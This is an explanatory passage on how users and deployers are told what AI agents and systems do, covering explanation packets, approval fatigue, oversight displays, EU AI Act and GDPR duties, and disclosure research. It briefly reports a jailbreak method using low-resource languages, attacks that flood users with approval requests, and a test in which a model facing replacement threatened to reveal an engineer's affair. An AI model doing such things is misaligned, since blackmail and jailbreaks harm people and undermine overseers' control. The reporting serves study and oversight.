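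Even with a complete record, users need the important parts pointed out in time to act on them. The group cites a commitment by major Chinese developers to show users the whole chain of execution and flag critical operations. It concludes that users who can't reasonably watch every step need to hear about consequential decisions while the agent is making them. For example, the traveller's log may accurately include the words "no refunds", but if she reads them a day after the agent has paid, she can no longer choose a different fare.

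This largely leaves the deployer to choose which decisions to flag. A booking site that wants quick sales has a reason to flag few, while one that fears complaints might flag so many that its customers stop reading. The group sets no threshold and cites no experiment showing which threshold works for users.

### An explanation packet for a non-refundable fare

Chaduvula and colleagues introduced the Minimal Explanation Packet, a proposal for what a sufficient explanation should contain. It combines an explanation that people can read, the evidence and context behind it, and signals of whether the explanation is reliable. The Singapore group describes the packet as a plan summary, tool inputs and outputs, and indicators of policy compliance, and wants these at each stage of a task.

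A policy check shows whether the agent kept to a rule, such as a spending limit, while a reliability check shows whether the agent's explanation matches what happened, for instance by running the same steps again. An agent that stayed within budget but described the wrong fare could pass the policy check and fail the reliability check.

Suppose the traveller has asked for a return flight from Dublin to Lisbon for under €300. She has also told the agent to ask before it buys anything that she can't cancel. The agent finds a non-refundable fare of €164 and a refundable one of €248 on the same flights. Before it pays, it could show her this packet:

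| Part | What the traveller sees |
|---|---|
| Plan summary | Book a flight, then a hotel near the conference. The next step is to pay for the flight. |
| Tool input | Dublin to Lisbon, out 13 May, back 16 May, one adult |
| Tool output | €164 with no refund, or €248 with a full refund, with a link to the airline's fare rules |
| Policy checks | Both fares are under €300. The cheaper one breaks the rule about purchases you can't cancel, so payment is on hold. |
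| Reliability check | The dates, prices and refund terms match the airline's payment page. |
| Decision for you | Save €84, or keep the option to cancel? |

The agent can't settle this from the prices alone, because it doesn't know how likely she is to cancel. If that probability is p, the refundable fare costs her less on average when

248 × (1 − p) < 164

which is true when p is above about 34%. If the conference hasn't confirmed her talk, she may well want the dearer ticket. A log that listed every fare and every click would contain the same facts, but she would have to find them and realise that they called for a decision.

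Any error in the agent's record can carry over into the packet. If the agent wrote "refundable" without opening the fare rules, the packet would repeat the mistake. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a way to expose such gaps. For each requirement, the method infers from the agent's next action whether the agent is treating the requirement as settled. It then compares this with what the agent wrote and what came back from outside sources. An agent that paid for the ticket would be acting as if the refund question were settled. If the only support was the agent's own note, with nothing from the airline, the explanation could point out the mismatch.

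Chaduvula and colleagues tested parts of the packet on logs, not on users. An agent attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks, and another model, GPT-5, looked through the logs for six kinds of fault. The most telling was losing track of the situation, as when an agent goes on treating a cancelled booking as valid. The judge found this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. (These percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, while the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28, so they are approximate.)

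Other warnings would have been much less useful to a traveller. The judge found poor error handling in about 68% of both failed and successful runs, and incorrect tool use in 32% of failures and 45% of successes. A packet that displayed every such warning would often alarm people whose bookings were fine. Chaduvula and colleagues leave testing with people to future work, so their results don't show whether the packet helps users catch mistakes.

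### Do people read what they approve?

People who face many permission requests tend to start approving them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. An agent that asks permission before every action can cause this. According to the Singapore group's account of human oversight, attackers might exploit approval fatigue by flooding a user with requests or presenting a harmful action in a harmless-looking summary.

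Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent used mainly for programming, approved 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

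Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests for approval. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product, an automatic check that replaces most of these requests. Still, one would expect such a drop if approval became a habit.

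People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests about single actions. Part of this gap may exist because a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, it suggests that a traveller booking a trip through an agent would learn more from one question about her itinerary than from 40 questions about individual clicks.

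### What experienced users do

Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic interprets the difference as people moving from checking every action in advance to watching for signs of trouble.

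That reading is plausible, but the figures don't show that people stepped in at the right moments. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up earlier. Not every interruption is supervision, either. Users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

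Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. The traveller's question about refunds is an example of this. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

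Users who let an agent run on its own have more to catch up on when they return. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Few of the actions in a long run are likely to need a decision from the user. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so users who had to approve every action would almost always be reviewing something they could probably undo.

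These figures are estimates, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and the reasons for stopping. Almost all the evidence on experienced users comes from programming, where people can test the result before they release it. The traveller can't test a non-refundable ticket before she buys it, so letting an agent run and correcting it later may be expensive for her, even if it is reasonable for a programmer.

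Interviews with developers also suggest that they don't review everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers as showing that they oversee agents through spot checks and rules of thumb. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that 12 of its own 17 interviewees worked at one company, and that the interviewees gave their agents relatively small jobs that were easy to review afterwards. Spot checks could be riskier on longer tasks, because there is more to miss.

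### Too much detail or too little?

Mistakes are hard to find in a full trace, and a short summary can leave them out. In a second study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. The third display listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Twelve people used all three displays and could also open the full trace.

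| Display | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart showed that the agent had visited the right website but not that it had misread the page, so it was easy to trust a process that only looked reasonable. The list of requirements drew attention to the result, but some people found the list hard to relate to what the agent had done. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the differences between the displays may be due to how hard the tasks were.

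A new display then linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the full trace. In a test with 12 new people, accuracy was 77% with this display and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48 in each condition. When people spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

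The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence, because the display showed a tick even when the agent's trace wrongly stated that it had met a requirement. The traveller's packet has the same weakness, since a tick beside "under €300" makes the price look settled whether or not the agent included the baggage fee. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, and an automatic system might do worse.

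Showing users less can also hide information they need. Participants valued the list of assumptions and wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. An agent that can't find a youth price should show that the price is missing, because users can't easily tell an estimate from a fact once it is part of a total. Asking about every assumption would bring back approval fatigue, so it might be better for the agent to list minor assumptions and interrupt users only for those that could change the outcome.

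In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. Participants were happy to delegate searching and settings, but wanted to make important decisions themselves, especially financial ones that were hard to reverse. One agent, OpenAI's Operator, asked for confirmation before placing an order, but participants were frustrated when it chose between several reasonable options without consulting them. For the traveller, a final request to confirm payment would come too late if the agent had already picked the fare and accepted insurance the website had preselected.

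The layout of Operator and similar agents also forced people to divide their attention, because the written plan appeared beside the live screen. Even so, in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent, and they sometimes avoided it without recognising it as manipulation.

Researchers have tested traces, flowcharts, linked summaries and lists of assumptions on users, but the tests in Magentic-UI involved only a dozen people at a time, all from a large technology firm. The evidence for the Minimal Explanation Packet comes from an AI judge, and the Singapore group's advice on flagging decisions rests on expert agreement and industry practice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent never pointed out to its user, along with evidence the user could check.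 That could show whether a monitor can produce good flags, but not whether users would act on them, and the 1,053 testers give reason to doubt that they would.

To test the packet fairly, researchers could give some travellers a full trace, some a packet before each payment, and some only a flag when a purchase was irreversible. They would plant mistakes in some of the bookings, then count how many each group caught before paying and how often people stopped a booking that was fine.

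### What agent makers disclose

A good display shows what an agent is doing now, but users also need to know beforehand what it tends to get wrong. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They relied on public material and correspondence with the developers, and did not test the agents.

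No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) had no public information. If those 135 are among the 227, about 8% of the remaining entries were empty. A customer could therefore usually find out what an agent costs and which tools it uses, but not how its maker checked that it was safe.

Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute, because a model that answers questions about flights well may still make mistakes when it fills in a payment form. An empty entry means that Staufer and colleagues found no public account of safety tests, though the company may have run some. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

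Most of the agents also didn't disclose by default that they were AI, to their users or third parties. The traveller knows that she is using an agent, but the hotel clerk who receives its request for a late check-in may not. If the request contains an odd mistake, the clerk has less reason to suspect a software error and check with her.

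## What do laws and standards require users to be told, and can users follow it?

Under EU law, a hotel clerk who gets a message from a traveller's AI agent may have to be told that it comes from an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists AI agents, chatbots and avatars among these systems. The duty covers only genuine two-way exchanges, so it would probably apply if the agent discussed a late check-in with the clerk, but not if it only sent one automatic notice.

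Providers can leave the notice out if it would be obvious to an average person who is reasonably well informed, careful and observant that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly because it deprives people of information.

Article 50 also applies to deployers. If they use a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data, they must tell people so, though they needn't explain what the system is for. They must also label deepfakes in a way people can notice without special tools. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

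According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, all this information must be clear, be given by the first interaction and comply with "applicable accessibility requirements". "Accessibility" here means disability access. A notice shown as a small grey icon is no use to a blind person if their screen reader skips it. But "applicable" suggests that the duty depends on other laws, such as the European Accessibility Act, which has covered consumer banking and online shops since June 2025.

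A person who gets such a notice learns that an AI is involved, but nothing about how it works. Article 50 might not entitle the refused loan applicant to even that notice, because the bank's assistant advises the loan officer and never communicates directly with the applicant.

### What the bank learns, and what the loan officer learns

Article 13 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring and hiring. The final wording, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. They must also come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" as well as "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers".

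For the bank's assistant, the instructions would have to cover:

- what the system is for and how accurate it proved in tests
- known circumstances that could make it less accurate
- foreseeable risks to people's safety or fundamental rights
- how people should oversee it, including any features that help them interpret its output
- how to collect and read its logs, where relevant

A bank that got all this information should learn, for instance, that the assistant is unreliable on self-employed applicants. But some of the most useful items are conditional. The provider must describe how the system performs for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the system's ability to help explain its own output only "where applicable". The provider of an assistant that can't explain itself could argue that the second item doesn't apply, but it would still have to show that deployers can interpret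 the output in some other way.

The draft of Article 13 used the word "users" where the final law uses "deployers", and Teodorescu and colleagues still quote the draft wording in their 2025 paper. The change mostly corrected a misleading word rather than taking a right away from ordinary people. The European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021) defined a user as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", and excluded personal, non-professional use. The final law defines a deployer in almost the same way. Neither version of the article entitles someone who asks a chatbot about their own finances at home to any information.

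The new word, "deployer", does make it easier to see that the loan officer is left out. The officer is a user in the ordinary sense, but the European Commission explains that employees who work under a company's instructions are not separate deployers. The provider must therefore give the instructions for use to the bank, which might file them with its legal department. The officer depends on the bank to pass on the warning about self-employed applicants.

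Article 4, on AI literacy, could have closed this gap, but lawmakers weakened it in July 2026. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they need only take measures to support the development of that knowledge, and don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy". The regulation's preamble gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason. A bank could therefore comply by offering a course, even if the officer understood the assistant no better afterwards.

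### What the applicant can ask for

The applicant's strongest rights come from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under Article 12, an organisation that handles personal data must tell people about this in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", using clear and plain language, especially when the information is meant for children. "Accessible" has its broad sense here, unlike in Article 50.

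Article 15 of the GDPR adds a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In the case of the Austrian customer's €10 phone contract, the Court of Justice applied Article 12's wording to the explanation itself. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, points out that the ruling also requires the explanation to be detailed enough for the person to use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, a court can examine the material in private, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lawyer's summary of the case.

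These GDPR rights may not help the loan applicant, because they concern decisions based solely on automated processing and a loan officer signed her refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Her rights may therefore depend on how the officer reached the decision. She has a good claim to an explanation if the officer followed whatever the assistant advised, and a weaker one if the officer thought hard about the case before agreeing, although the assistant may have influenced the result just as much.

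Article 86 of the AI Act would fill this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, even if a human approves them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

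Unlike Article 13, Article 86 doesn't use the word "correct". A court would very likely read "meaningful" as requiring a correct explanation, as the Court of Justice did when it asked for the procedure "actually applied" to the Austrian customer. But the bank's friendly letter about the 48-month term would look compliant even if it were false.

Lawyers can also disagree about how much the "main elements" include. BEUC argues that an explanation should let people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, because otherwise they can't make a useful complaint. It also wants companies to give explanations without being asked, and to give reasons for any refusal. It warns that without official guidelines, the right could become a "purely formal obligation".

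BEUC, which campaigns for consumers, goes well beyond the text in its interpretation. It also asks for evidence of bias against groups, which an explanation of one decision can hardly provide because such bias shows up only across many decisions.

### Which duties applied in December 2026

| Provision | Who informs whom | What about | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 12 and 15 | Organisations that handle personal data inform the person | Use of their data, and the logic of some automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
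| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers support their staff | AI literacy | In force, but weakened in July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers inform deployers | How a high-risk system works and where it fails | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers inform people who meet the system or its output | That AI is involved | In force since 2 August 2026 |
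| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers inform the person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of a decision | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but of doubtful effect |

Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Providers whose systems were already on the market had a short extension for this requirement, until 2 December 2026.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. BEUC complains in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) that people may now deal with AI in hiring, credit and insurance for years without the protections they were due to get in August 2026. The delay also covers a duty to tell people when a high-risk system helped make a decision about them. Until that duty applies, an applicant might have to ask for an explanation without knowing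 that AI was involved.

Some systems may be exempt from Article 13 for longer. According to the preamble to the European Union's regulation, if a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Several years later, a bank could still be using an assistant from 2027 and have no right to proper instructions. Developers tend to update language models often, so the exemption may not last long for those systems, depending on which updates count as significant.

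It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply to credit scoring. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the article isn't in the part of the Act that lawmakers postponed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system yet. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which already exists. Until a court or the Commission settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for her request.

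In June 2026, the EU was still working on a separate proposal to simplify the GDPR, according to BEUC, which feared the proposal would make it harder for people to find out how companies use their data.

### Guidance from the OECD, the United States and China

Much of the official language about understandable AI comes from non-binding documents, such as the OECD's principle on transparency and explainability. Under this principle, transparency means first of all disclosing that AI is in use, and then helping people understand how a system is developed, trained and operated. Explainability means that the people affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it. The OECD suggests, as one option, explaining why similar-looking cases had different outcomes. This would help a rejected loan applicant whose neighbour was approved in similar circumstances.

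The OECD doesn't generally expect companies to publish their source code or data, partly because these may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. It also asks for plain explanations only "where feasible and useful". Its reasons are that limiting a system to a few factors that people can grasp may make it less accurate, that explanations can conflict with privacy or security, and that small companies may find them expensive.

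The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two terms differently. It uses "explainability" for an account of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and "interpretability" for what the system's output means in the context of its purpose. Suppose the assistant puts an applicant's risk at 70%. An explanation in NIST's sense would describe how the system calculated the figure. An interpretation would clarify for the officer whether it means that 70 in 100 such borrowers default or only miss a payment.

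Most of the specialists Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used "interpretable" and "explainable" in almost the opposite way to NIST. A bank that asks a supplier for an "interpretable" system because it wants a model its engineers can inspect could therefore get a clear guide to the system's scores instead. Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires that deployers can "interpret a system's output", is closer to NIST's usage.

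In China, a national standards committee, TC260, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The first version asks developers to keep improving explainability so they can clearly explain a system's structure, reasoning and results. It says service providers should publish what a product can do, what its limits are and whom it is for. They should also explain in the contract or service agreement, in terms that are easy to understand, how users may use the product and what to watch out for.

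The framework also advises users to read the contract or service terms carefully before using a product, to learn what it does, what its limits are and how it handles their data. This advice is sensible, but it works only if people read the terms. Like the OECD and NIST documents, the framework is guidance rather than law, although China has separate, binding rules on labelling AI-generated content.

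### Do people read what companies give them?

Most people don't read privacy policies or terms of service. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. Three-quarters chose a quick sign-up option that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service required new members to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed this.

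Even if the students were careless, reading everything would have been unreasonable. McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that a typical American would need about 200 hours a year, or five working weeks, to read the policy of every website they visited. People use many more online services now.

Not everyone who reads a privacy policy understands it. For a 2019 *New York Times* article, Litman-Navarro tested the reading difficulty of 150 privacy policies from popular websites and apps. The great majority required more than college-level reading skills. The BBC's policy was an exception and was fairly readable, so privacy policies don't have to be hard to read.

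The GDPR has required clear and plain language since 2018. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) examined what the law had changed, using 6,278 English-language policies from inside and outside the EU. The policies had come to cover more of what companies do with data, but they had also become considerably longer. The 470 people who compared versions thought that the policies of EU websites had become better presented. The law requires information to be both complete and concise, and companies seem to have found completeness easier. They are more likely to be fined for leaving something out than for writing too much.

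### Model cards, system cards and the transparency index

AI developers describe their models in documents called model cards, or system cards if they also cover the safeguards and software around the model. Model cards were originally meant to be a page or two on what a model is for, how well it works for different groups and where it shouldn't be used.

Many model cards leave out the limitations and evaluation results that a cautious reader would look for first. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most often, while fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the sections on limitations or on evaluation. Many of these models come from hobbyists and students, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest companies.

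The largest companies have the opposite problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, ran to 120 pages, almost three times as many as the card for the company's previous model. At 400 words a page and 240 words a minute, it takes 200 minutes to read, and much of it concerns tests that only specialists would recognise. A loan officer could read all of it without learning whether the model handles irregular incomes well, because a general system card can't cover every use a bank might make of the model.

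The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose about their models. It gives one point for each of 100 items, ranging from training data and computing power to how people use the finished model.

| Edition | Average score out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, an open research project) |
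| December 2025 | 40 | 95 (IBM) |

In the 2025 edition, xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 points each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens after release. The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers replaced some items with harder ones and scored several companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, for the first time. Still, a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, as IBM has.

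The index measures whether information is public. A company could earn points for a technical appendix that no customer could understand, or for a statement that later proved wrong. A score of 95 therefore means experts have a lot of information to examine, but the refused applicant might learn as little from IBM's documents as from xAI's.

### People whom text and pictures leave out

Even a well-written notice doesn't work for everyone. In the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, 26% of adults in the participating OECD countries scored at or below the lowest level of literacy. People at that level can generally find a fact in a short, clearly organised text, but would struggle with a page of conditions and exceptions. Article 50's standard is an average person who is well informed and observant, which is a poor guide to what these adults will notice. The Commission's non-binding guidelines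 of July 2026 ask for special consideration for children and vulnerable people, according to a summary by TrustArc, a company that sells privacy software.

Blind people may be unable to check a description even when they can easily obtain it. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues first observed six people who were blind or had low vision as they went through posts with automatic picture descriptions, some of them wrong. The participants trusted the descriptions a great deal. If one didn't fit the rest of the post, they tended to invent details to reconcile the two.

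The researchers then tested different wordings on 100 blind and visually impaired people. Participants more often blamed a mismatch on a computer error when the description stressed the chance that it was wrong, and more often assumed that some detail was missing when it stressed the chance that it was right. Both wordings can express the same probability, as in "70% sure" and "a 30% chance of error".

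Current models describe pictures far better than those of 2017, so users meet fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder to catch because people have less reason to suspect them. A blind applicant who photographs the bank's letter and has an app read it aloud can't easily tell whether the app misread the 25% limit as 75%. Disability access laws might ensure that the app works with her screen reader, but she would need a second source, such as a text version from the bank, to check the app's reading. She also can't use explanations that rely on a picture, like the highlighted path that helped people check a maze, unless someone finds an equivalent in words or sound.

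Language barriers exclude many more people. Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025). They found that the research focused mainly on English, that the gap between English and other languages had grown, and that even widely spoken languages such as Chinese got little attention. Papers on English often didn't state which language they had studied, as if the results held for all languages.

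Safety test results in one language don't always hold in another. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with less than 1% of the requests in English, but an attacker who could try several of these languages succeeded with 79% of the requests. Developers have improved their safeguards since, but the result shows why translating a safety document isn't enough. Even a perfect translation of the English test results would have misled a Zulu speaker about how the model behaves in Zulu. She would need tests in her own language and a document about them that she could read.

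### Does disclosure give people an illusion of control?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure rarely helps people make better decisions. Lawmakers like it because it demands little of them and offends few people, and when it fails they tend to ask for more of it. A notice about an AI system might even do harm, by making people feel protected when they aren't or by letting a company shift the blame to anyone who didn't read it.

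In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of American internet users believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects about them confidential, though such a policy may say that the company sells it. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) found that people who had more control over whether their answers would be published revealed more sensitive information, even when strangers were more likely to see it. A "why?" button could similarly lead a loan officer to rely more on an AI assistant because she could ask for its reasons, whether or not she ever did.

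Defenders of disclosure can reply that a document doesn't need many readers to be useful. Hardly any of Claude's users are likely to have read the 120-page system card that Anthropic published in 2025, but journalists did, and they reported a test in which the model, faced with replacement, threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. Millions of people learned about it from the news. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* and the *AI Agent Index* turn thousands of pages into scores and tables that a company's customers can compare. In the Austrian credit case, a court's expert knew what to ask for, which the customer could hardly have worked out alone.

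This reply is convincing for public documents, but it means that a good one must be detailed enough for auditors and journalists. They can cope with length and technical language, but can't do much with a document that is short, friendly and vague. A company that writes one text for everybody will probably serve either these experts or its users badly. The obvious remedy is to write a full record for experts and a separate page for users, and to let the experts check that the page agrees with the record.

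It also assumes that the experts can follow what they are given. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the report of the Singapore group, warn that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. They ask, on behalf of overseers rather than users, that these internal systems remain "accessible and controllable". If even a developer's own staff can't follow how an AI reviewer came to approve a model, publishing the review won't help an outside auditor much.

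The reply works less well for explanations of individual decisions, because these go to one person. If the applicant doesn't understand her letter, no journalist will come across it by chance, but she and other applicants can pass their letters on. A consumer organisation that collected 500 refusal letters from the same bank could look for cases with the same stated reasons and different outcomes, and ask the bank to explain them. It could also check whether one group of applicants kept getting the same doubtful reason. For this, the letters would have to give specific facts, such as the length of the loan and the limit that applied, even if most recipients only wanted to know whether to try again.
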